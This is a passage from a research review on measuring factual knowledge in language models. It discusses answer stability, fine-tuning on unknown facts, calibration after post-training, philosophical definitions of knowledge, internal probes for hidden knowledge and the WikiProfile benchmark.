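### Later fine-tuning experiments

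Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, ran a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They sorted 21,036 questions into Unknown, MaybeKnown and HighlyKnown, taught the model some of the Unknown facts, and sorted all the questions again.

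| New facts taught | Questions that moved to a better category | Questions that moved to a worse category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 6.7% | 17.2% |
| 500 | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| 3,000 | 22.2% | 23.5% |

More questions got worse than better every time, which supports the earlier warning. Training on ten new facts did more harm than training on 500, apparently because the model began to repeat a few answers. Before training, its most common answer was "Animalia", which it gave 661 times. After training on ten facts, it gave "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times. The improvements at the bottom of the table are less impressive than they look, because the 3,000 facts taught made up 14% of the questions tested.

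The first row is the closest these studies come to repeating the test on an unchanged model. Teaching the model a single fact moved almost 9% of the questions to another category, but only nine questions moved between Unknown and HighlyKnown. Nearly all the moves were therefore into or out of MaybeKnown, where a few different answers are enough to change the label. The comparison is imperfect because even this small amount of training changed the model's behaviour, reducing the number of questions it refused to answer from 3,189 to 758.

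Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing in facts that the model already knows. Adding ten of these for each of the 3,000 new facts reduced the share of questions that got worse from 23.5% to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts, compared with 98% without the additions. This fits the earlier finding that the harm comes from learning new facts, not merely from their presence in the training data. The results were less discouraging in a smaller check on Mistral-7B, where 15.9% of the questions improved and 10.6% got worse after training on one new fact and one paraphrase of it.

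*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns new facts, the answers to those facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The repetition of "Alençon" may be an extreme case of this. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses SliCK to identify new facts, with 20 runs per question. Its remedy is self-distillation, in which a copy of the model saved early in training serves as a teacher for the rest of training.

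### Reasoning before answering

Fang and Tang used the K-(CSA)² categories to compare models with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Each model's category score is the average number of points its answers earn, with six for Highly Known, five for Maybe Known, and so on down to one for Confident Unknown. If 60% of a model's answers are Highly Known and 40% are Maybe Known, its score is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6.

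Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of all four models discussed, but accuracy fell slightly for two of them, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2-0.5b. This can happen because the score also rises when a model varies its wrong answers. A question that moves from Confident Unknown to Unconfident Unknown adds two points without any correct answers.

Fang and Tang also claim in their abstract that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, changes the structure of its knowledge. Their experiments don't isolate this effect, because they compare base models with the developers' instruction-following versions, which usually combine several kinds of training. The instruction-following versions generally did worse than the base models when answering from memory without chain-of-thought prompting, but they gained more from such prompting and from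 a supporting text.

Most of the improvements were on questions that started in the four lowest categories. Some of this is unavoidable, because questions in the bottom category cannot move down and those in the top category cannot move up. With seven answers per question, questions also often change category by chance. In the earlier example of a model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, a question first labelled Confident Unknown would seem to improve in 47% of repeats with the same prompt.

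When Fang and Tang added a supporting text, the uncertain categories shrank, but the share of Confident Unknown stayed high. This resembles KScope's finding that consistent wrong answers are hard to correct. The high share may also reflect the exact-match scoring, which SliCK also uses. A model that always answered "the planet Jupiter" instead of "Jupiter" would count as confidently wrong.

They also tracked two small Pythia models during their original training. The category score fell at first, as the models went from giving scattered wrong answers to repeating the same ones. Accuracy rose steadily, so it would not have revealed this shift on its own.

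### Are most facts simply known or unknown?

A scheme with several intermediate categories is useful only if enough facts fall into them. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found few such facts. They asked eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, for individual facts needed to answer Wikipedia, programming and mathematics questions, and collected ten responses per fact from each model. They counted a fact as known if the correct answer was the most frequent one. The share of correct responses was mostly close to 1 for known facts and close to 0 for unknown ones.

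The definition explains part of this, since it sorts the facts by the same responses it then describes. But a fact could count as known with only four correct responses out of ten, so the definition alone doesn't force the shares towards 0 and 1. The result agrees with KScope's finding that models have consistent knowledge more often than conflicting knowledge.

Feng and colleagues go further and conclude that models are "clearly aware" when they don't know a fact. Their figures don't support this, because a model has a share of 0 whether it gives the same wrong answer ten times, gives ten different wrong answers or says that it doesn't know. Many of the Wikipedia facts were also newer than the models' training data, so a model could confidently give an answer that used to be true.

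The number of facts in the middle categories depends on the questions and on how much the prompts vary. Gekhman and colleagues, who varied the solved examples in the prompt, classified 40% of their facts as MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether models could use facts they lacked once those facts were added to the prompt. The questions required several steps, and a response passed only if its answer was right and its reasoning included every necessary fact. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate rose from 23% to 71%, but the largest Llama-3.2 model's rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%. On the programming questions, GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate hardly changed (36% and 37%). Models also failed to use facts they had stated correctly when asked directly, so a "known" label doesn't guarantee that a model will use the fact in a longer task.

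### Which predictions have independent support

The best-supported prediction is that learning many unknown facts through fine-tuning can damage a model's existing knowledge. This effect appeared in both PaLM 2-S and Llama-3.1-8B, with different questions and training methods, although the steady linear decline seen in PaLM 2-S did not appear in Llama-3.1-8B. It is also well established that a supporting text can make a model's answers stable, at least on direct questions.

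KScope and K-(CSA)² both give some support to the claim that consistent wrong answers are harder to correct, but scoring and random label changes could explain part of the effect. The benefit of training on MaybeKnown facts and the ranking of text features each rest mainly on one study.

None of these studies tests whether KScope's five statuses predict a model's behaviour better than the share of correct answers alone. A direct test would record both for each question, then give the model a text or train it, and check on new questions whether knowing the status improves the prediction.

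## Does a stable answer show that the model knows it?

KScope may label a model's knowledge "consistent correct" even if the model has not stored the fact. When asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, a model might answer "Röntgen" every time because it learned that fact, or because it gives his name whenever a question mentions an early physics prize. Asking who received the 1902 prize would help distinguish these explanations. Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman shared that prize, so a model that still answers "Röntgen" is probably relying on an association between his name and early physics prizes.

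Stability, correctness and knowledge are therefore separate properties. Stability is often evidence of correctness, but how strong this evidence is depends on the questions.

### Adding a sentence that should not matter

If a model has a firm basis for its answer, an irrelevant sentence before the question shouldn't change it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, turned this idea into a measure called cross-contextual consistency, or C3. They had GPT-4.1 write sentences on the same broad topic as each question that neither gave away the answer nor contradicted it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they noted that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They collected 30 answers to each question alone and 30 with added sentences, and then calculated

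C3 = 1 − D(P, P′)

P is the answer distribution for the original question, P′ is the average distribution over the versions with an added sentence, and D is a distance between the two, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Wu and colleagues tested whether C3 predicts correctness using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers that score above each threshold against the share of wrong answers that do. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

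These are the averages over 16 models:

| Test | Task | AUROC of repeated sampling | AUROC of C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| FActScore | Longer factual texts | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | Multiple-choice questions | 0.577 | 0.597 |

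On average across models, stability predicts correctness well on SVAMP but only slightly better than chance on high-school statistics, partly because the statistics test includes a sizeable group of questions on which the answers hardly shift but are mostly wrong. Results also differ widely between models. On the statistics questions, the AUROC of C3 was 0.79 for the largest Llama-3.1 model and 0.75 for GPT-4.1, but 0.49 for GPT-4.1-nano. For four of the 16 models, C3 did worse than repeated sampling alone.

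Most stable answers can be wrong even when the AUROC is high. Suppose 80% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong answers are stable, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. If the model is right on 80% of the questions, 94% of its stable answers are correct. If it is right on only 10%, as can happen on a hard test, 31% of its stable answers are correct.

C3 also measures how much the answers shift, not how much they vary. A model that splits its answers evenly between Röntgen and Curie, both with and without the added sentences, therefore gets a perfect score of 1. With only 30 answers in each condition, Röntgen's share would typically differ between the two by about 13 percentage points by chance, compared with 6 points for a model that names him 95% of the time. Some of C3's success may therefore come from ordinary variation between answers, so a tester should report both the variation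 and the shift.

The added sentences also need to be neutral. Wu and colleagues found that the sentences didn't change the overall number of correct answers on the statistics questions. But some sentences could help and others mislead, with the effects cancelling out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't prove each sentence is neutral.

### Asking about related facts

Context that supports a wrong answer has a much larger effect. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added interfering text to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their example, the model names Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switches to Jacob Palis after other AI agents agree on Palis.

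Xu et al. conclude that agreement between samples is only a superficial sign of belief. However, a person who knows the answer might also give in when all their colleagues disagree. The drop shows that the model's answers were easy to override, but it doesn't show that the model had not stored the facts.

A second experiment tells us more about knowledge. Xu and colleagues asked models about facts related to each target fact, such as its prerequisites and implications, with about eight related facts for each target. They combined the results in a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief:

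S = p × (p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_m)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of correct answers to the target question, and p_1 to p_m are the shares for the m related questions. If a model always answers the target and seven of eight related questions correctly, but gets the eighth right only one time in ten, the score is 0.1^(1/8), or about 0.75. If it never gets the eighth right, the score is 0, which seems harsh for a single gap.

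The score predicted how well answers withstood pressure from other agents. Xu and colleagues compared the 35% of facts with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points in the high-scoring group and by 23 to 29 points in the low-scoring group. Every fact in both groups had started with a perfect record across repeated answers, so repeating the questions could not have revealed this difference.

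### Answers inferred from a name or a phrase

A model can give a stable answer about a person it has never encountered. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, distinguished recall of a specific fact from three shortcuts:

- The model infers the answer from the sound of a name, such as South Korean citizenship for Kye Ji-Su.
- The model gives an answer that often accompanies the phrase, such as "London" after "Adam Doe was born in".
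- The model picks an answer that shares words with the name in the question.

Saynova and colleagues generated invented people and asked GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models to complete sentences about them. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's three most probable answers under at least five paraphrases. For each model, they collected roughly 1,900 to 2,100 invented facts with confident answers that matched one of the shortcuts. The models could not have memorised facts about people who don't exist, so agreement across paraphrases did not separate recall from inference. The totals don't show how common shortcuts are, because the researchers searched for such cases. All three models are also old.

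The same problem affects research that treats every correct answer as recall. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that earlier studies had used because GPT-2 XL completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on shortcuts. They also judged, from the low number of views of the subjects' Wikipedia pages, that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts.

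Changing the name can expose these shortcuts. If a model says that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, a tester can ask about an invented person with a similar name. If the model says "Sweden" again, the name is enough to produce that answer. The model might still have stored Lindgren's birthplace, because both routes lead to the same answer. People whose names suggest the wrong country are better tests. The writer Tove Jansson has a Swedish-sounding name but was born in Helsinki, so the name alone would lead a model to the wrong answer. To detect a shortcut based on the phrase, the tester can keep the sentence and substitute names from many countries. If "London" remains the most common answer, the phrase is probably producing it.

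### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that show no sign of uncertainty. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the greedy one. This criterion is much stricter than KScope's "consistent wrong", although the lower temperature makes agreement easier.

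They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be stable, as Fang and Tang also found with more accurate models. This doesn't mean that its stable answers are less reliable overall, because it may also give more stable correct answers.

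Methods that look for disagreement between samples can't find these errors. One such method, which calculates entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. When the tester calculates entropy from the 15 samples that defined a self-consistent error, the entropy is zero because all the samples agree. A correct answer can at best tie with the error, and looks less reliable if its samples vary, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. The two results slightly above 0.5 probably reflect differences in how Tan and colleagues sampled or grouped the answers.

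A model may give a stable wrong answer because its training data repeats a common misconception. Many people believe, for instance, that Einstein received the Nobel Prize for relativity, but the citation singled out his law of the photoelectric effect. If a model always answers "relativity", a tester can ask whether the Nobel citation mentioned the photoelectric effect. A "yes" would suggest that the model has also stored the correct fact. If the model says "no", the misconception would seem to fit with its other answers and look more like a false belief than an isolated mistake.

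Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions and biases from later training as possible causes but don't test either. One result suggests that widely shared misconceptions explain only some of the errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If most of these errors came from popular misconceptions, models trained on similar web text should share more of them, although the larger model may also have avoided some because it knew more. Putting the same question to a different model is an easy way to catch many stable errors, but it won't catch those that both models learned.

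### Training that narrows the answers

Post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions, can make its answers more uniform without giving it new evidence for them.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the samples with its accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has a 70% share. Base models were usually well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models often were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

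Their explanation starts with base training, which rewards accurate text prediction. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of that answer would improve the model's predictions, so training should remove the excess if the model can easily learn the correction. To apply the correction, the model must be able to tell how likely each answer is before it starts writing, which is difficult when the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet produced. Post-training rewards something other than accurate text prediction, so it needn't preserve calibration.

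This limits what we can infer from KScope's counts, because KScope has the model reason before it answers. If a model names Röntgen 90 times out of 100, we can't conclude that the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. They measured the expected calibration error:

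ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

This formula sorts the probabilities a model assigns to answers into ten bands. For each band b, it compares the average probability with the share of answers that are correct, then weights the difference by n_b/N, where n_b is the number of answers in the band and N is the total number of answers. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised the calibration error by 13.1. For Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 49% to 57%, while the calibration error rose from 6% to 38%.

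Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a possible cause called preference collapse, in which training towards preferred responses moves probability away from alternatives that might be right. This would also make sampled answers more alike. A model that split its answers between Röntgen and Curie before post-training might name one of them almost every time afterwards.

The most direct check is to ask the base version the same question, if the developer has released it. If the base version's answers vary and the post-trained version's do not, post-training probably produced the stability. That stability may be justified, since post-training also raised accuracy. When there is no base version to test, questions about implied facts are more useful than further repetitions. A model that always names Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in Physics, but says the prize was for research on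 radioactivity, has a stable answer but lacks the facts that should go with it.

Asking a model whether it is sure is a poor way to test whether it knows the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier message or as the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how confidence was measured.

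*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that differences between paraphrases made up a larger share of the total variation in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the base version. Post-training may therefore make answers to the same wording more alike without making answers to different wordings agree. That would raise the intraclass correlation and lower the effective sample size. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, both from 2023.

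### What philosophical accounts require

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, but nearly all their accounts require more than repeating a true answer. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five accounts to language models. In each of them, p is a statement such as "Röntgen received the first Nobel Prize in physics":

| Account | When a model knows p |
|---|---|
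| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p and everything that follows from it, without believing anything that implies p is false |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and its belief has a justification that others can at least partly interpret |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth |
| Predictive accuracy | The model probably has true beliefs about p and the relevant facts that follow from it |
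| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's store of knowledge, and no simpler concepts define what that means |

Fierro and colleagues define simple belief as high confidence in p compared with the alternatives. Repeated answers can be evidence of simple belief, but the first four accounts of knowledge add conditions about justification, motive or other facts. The fifth adds almost nothing if whatever a model outputs counts as part of its store of knowledge, and Fierro and colleagues recommend using the other four.

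They illustrated the true-belief account with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Its last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on this account the model did not know that they are. It did meet the predictive standard, because the rule that mammals don't lay eggs holds for most mammals.

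The true-belief standard seems too strict here. Many people would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't, and still know that platypuses are mammals. Taken literally, the standard requires anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them, which no person does. A standard that people fail this badly can't be what we ordinarily mean by knowledge, so it makes more sense to test a reasonable sample of implications.

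Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that current language models don't know things and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. Part of this disagreement seems to be about what "know" means, since the two groups preferred somewhat different definitions.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, approach the question from inside the model. They propose four requirements for treating something in a model's internal states as a belief, and a model can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

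| Requirement | What it demands | What repeated answers test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs | Whether the answer to one question is right |
| Coherence | It stays consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements | Consistency across rewordings, if the tester uses paraphrases |
| Uniformity | The same kind of representation works across different subjects | Nothing |
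| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output | Only whether the model gives the answer when asked for it |

Some of these requirements can be tested through a model's answers. To test coherence, a tester can ask whether the first physics prize went to a woman and check whether the reply is consistent with "Röntgen". To test use, the tester can set a task that depends on the fact without asking for it, such as putting several laureates in order. Feng and colleagues found that models sometimes fail to use facts that they state correctly when asked directly. Uniformity concerns how a model represents truth internally, so no set of answers can establish it.

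Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not value them. A model's output also depends on more than its beliefs, so a model that consistently misreports what it believes can give the same false answers as one that believes them.

### Is a disposition to answer correctly enough?

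For many practical purposes, "the model knows who won the prize" only has to mean that the model reliably gives the right answer in the situations that matter. A company deciding which questions its chatbot can answer without looking anything up may not care whether the model recalls an answer or infers it from a name, as long as the answers are right often enough.

This view has philosophical support. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. Decision theorists derive a person's beliefs from their preferences, and people explained each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs long before they could look inside a brain. The predictive account in Fierro and colleagues' table is also close to this practical view. Most of the philosophers they surveyed disagreed with that account, although the researchers suggest that the word "useful" in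 the survey may have misled some of them.

Even if knowledge is defined as a disposition, it requires more than repeatedly giving the same answer to one question. Someone who knows that Röntgen received the first Nobel Prize in Physics will also tend to reject the claim that Curie did, and to place him before Einstein in a chronological list of laureates. A model that only repeats his name when asked who won has a much narrower disposition.

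The difference can matter even to the company with the chatbot. Suppose 90% of the people its users ask about were born in the country their name suggests. A model that relies on names would give perfectly stable answers and be right 90% of the time, but it would be wrong about everyone born elsewhere. The company could not tell from the average accuracy that all the errors fall on this group.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) mainly object that a language model's behaviour is too limited to support claims about belief, because such models only output probabilities for the next token and don't plan for the long term. AI agents, like those that Sun and colleagues studied, now search for information and respond to evidence, so there is more behaviour to observe. For example, an agent might name Röntgen when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, but search for Curie when it needs details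 about the first winner. Asking the question directly a hundred times might not reveal this inconsistency.

Testing for a wider disposition, by also asking related questions, needn't take many more answers. Xu and colleagues collected 30 answers to each target question and ten to each of about eight related questions, or roughly 110 per fact. KScope uses 100 answers for a single question.

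## Can a model know an answer that it never gives?

Questions about related facts can show that a model has little knowledge to support a stable answer, but they still depend on what the model writes. A model that has stored a fact but never states it would fail every test described so far. *Inside-Out* looked for such facts in models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to its output.

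### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Their definition of knowledge starts from a score, S(q, a), which estimates how likely it is that answer a to question q is correct. If A is the set of correct answers and B the set of plausible wrong ones, then

K_q = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (|A| × |B|)

where a comes from A and b from B. K_q is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. It is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question, except that a tie counts as zero instead of half. K is the average of K_q over all paraphrases of the question, and the model has full knowledge of the fact if K is 1.

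The same model can have a different K for each way of scoring. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, and *Inside-Out* tests three of them. One is the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities:

P(a | q) = P(a_1 | q) × P(a_2 | q, a_1) × ... × P(a_n | q, a_1, ..., a_(n−1))

Another adjusts this probability for the answer's length. The third, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "correct" when the tester shows it a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct.

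The internal score comes from a linear classifier, often called a probe. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than any external score.

The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

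| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K for this question | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

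The two correct and four wrong answers form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers by the model's probability of writing it, and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none. The classifier ranks both above all four. Its highest score is only 0.465, so it doesn't rate any of the answers as more likely right than wrong. K depends only on the order of the answers.

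### How often the classifier does better

The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these facts are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer. For each question, the researchers collected a greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, and another language model compared them with the reference answer. For 64% of the questions, none of the collected answers matched the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

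The classifier gave a higher average K than the best external score for every model and every kind of fact. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50) and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so these models could often recognise a correct answer that they were unlikely to write.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer to these candidates, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one in cases that made up 9% of all questions. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only the cases where the model's probability of writing the true answer was below 1%.

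Luck can explain few of these cases. The paper's check of its automatic grader implies that a question about a spouse had more than 200 different candidate answers on average. On such a question, a random ranking would put the true answer first less than 1% of the time. The classifier ranked it first on 9 of the 56 questions (about 16%) that none of 1,000 samples answered correctly.

The same data suggest that some correct samples were lucky guesses. At least one of the 1,000 answers was correct on 44.3% of the questions, but the most common answer was correct on only 22.0%. The answer with the highest classifier score was correct on 23.7%, so the classifier missed an available correct answer about half the time. This is another reason to doubt SliCK's rule that a single correct answer is enough to count a fact as known.

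### What a wrong or absent status leaves open

With the probabilities in the Volvo example, Gemma would answer "BMW" about three times in four. A free-form version of KScope that could handle the many rarer answers would classify this as consistent wrong knowledge. That would describe the answers correctly, but the model could still have information connecting this B58 with Volvo. A model classified as having absent knowledge could likewise have information about the correct answer. A developer who took either status to mean that the model lacks a fact might train the model on it when a different prompt would have been enough.

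KScope's lists of options usually include the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it, as with P(True). The model's status could therefore be "consistent wrong" when it answers freely and "consistent correct" when it chooses from a list, and both could be accurate.

On about five in six of the questions that 1,000 samples failed to answer, the classifier didn't rank the true answer first either. It may have missed information that a better classifier would find, but these cases provide no evidence that the model has full knowledge. We therefore shouldn't assume from this result that the model has hidden knowledge of the right answer to most questions it gets wrong.

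"Never" also refers to a single wording of each question. The definition of K averages over paraphrases, but the experiment used only one wording to save computation. A thousand failures limit the probability of a correct answer to about 0.3% under that wording, but another might elicit the answer easily. The 9% may therefore include facts that the model could state if the question were worded differently. For the roughly 150 questions per model in this group, a follow-up could collect 50 answers to each of 20 paraphrases.

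### Does the classifier read knowledge or judge answers?

Unlike the model's own output, a trained classifier draws on thousands of examples labelled correct or wrong. It could learn from them what correct answers generally look like, and its success would then be weak evidence that the model had stored a particular fact.

*Inside-Out* trained its classifier on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer from the same model. If the training data had included questions the model couldn't answer, the classifier might have learned to detect whether the model knows the topic instead of which answer is right. With invented wrong answers, it might have learned to detect text to which the model assigns low probability. The training data also excluded the test questions, including questions about the same couple with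 the spouses' names swapped.

Ranking answers to the same question also helps, because a general signal that the question is easy would not favour one candidate over another. The classifier isn't just reproducing the model's output probabilities, because it would then place near the bottom any answers that the model never wrote.

But the classifier could have learned other shortcuts from its training examples. Every correct example matched the spelling in the reference database exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which can produce odd text. The classifier may have learned to prefer names that look like database entries, and the true answers that the researchers added to the test came from the same database. The same record label can also be the correct answer to both a training question and a test question, so the classifier could have learned which labels are good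 guesses. Learning good guesses wouldn't help much with questions about spouses, where the classifier also did better than the external scores.

A useful control would be to remove or replace the question and measure how well a classifier still ranks the answers. *Inside-Out* doesn't report this test, but Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran it on logic problems in which models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. A classifier on the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had an AUROC of 0.96 with the right premises and 0.82 with no premises, so much of its success came from the conclusion's wording. For wrong conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, the AUROC fell from 0.92 with the premises to 0.59 without them, which is better evidence that the model had used the premises.

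Villuri and colleagues also found that most of the supposedly hidden information was already in the output probabilities. The small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 problems, although half of the conclusions were wrong. But the margin by which "yes" led "no" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the cut-off for "yes" from a margin of zero to about 2.93 increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.980 for the margin and 0.989 for the classifier, so the hidden states added little.

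Repeated sampling could detect some of this information, but KScope's statuses would discard it. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible replies, a margin of 2.93 means a 95% probability of "yes". A model might answer "yes" 97% of the time for valid conclusions and 92% of the time for invalid ones. KScope would classify the model's knowledge as consistent and correct for the valid conclusions, and as consistent and wrong for the invalid ones.

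The badly placed cut-off doesn't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because K has no cut-off. The paper's comparison with P(True) tests whether the output probabilities rank the answers correctly, and for Llama they scored fairly close to the classifier. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is a bigger problem for *Inside-Out*. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the AUROC was 0.95 for the visible features and 0.82 for the hidden states.

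That test isn't directly comparable, because all of its problems were synthetic and the models often failed by writing fragments, while a wrong answer about someone's spouse is usually a complete name. It still shows why a study of factual questions needs a baseline that is given only the answer.

Even a classifier that passes these tests may find information that the model doesn't use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) lists this among the standard criticisms of the method, along with sensitivity to the classifier's size and training data. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports training one classifier to find the correct option and another to find the option the model would choose. The hidden states contained both signals, but the two diverged. When they differ, the hidden states contain information about the correct option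 that doesn't determine the model's answer. Such information doesn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use a belief in producing its output.

The definition of hidden knowledge also has a problem. A model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states, so the best possible internal score can't be worse than the best external one. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its existence. The measured gap also depends on which scores the researchers try, and a better prompt for P(True), or a trained combination of the three external scores, might reduce it.

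### Separating storage from recall without looking inside

Calderon and colleagues test encoding (whether a model has stored a fact) and recall using only its answers, so their method also works on models whose developers don't release the weights. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. The ten questions are:

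- Two tests of encoding, which include the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name. One asks the model to continue the text and the other asks who the bassist was.
- Four tests of recall without the text. Two ask for the bassist and two, called reverse questions, ask for the band.
- Multiple-choice versions of the four recall questions.

The researchers collected eight responses to each question at temperature 1, about 4.5 million in total across 13 models, with and without reasoning before the answer. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are correct. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions.

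Combining the tests gives five profiles, shown here for four of the models as a percentage of facts:

| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 |
| Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 |
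| Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

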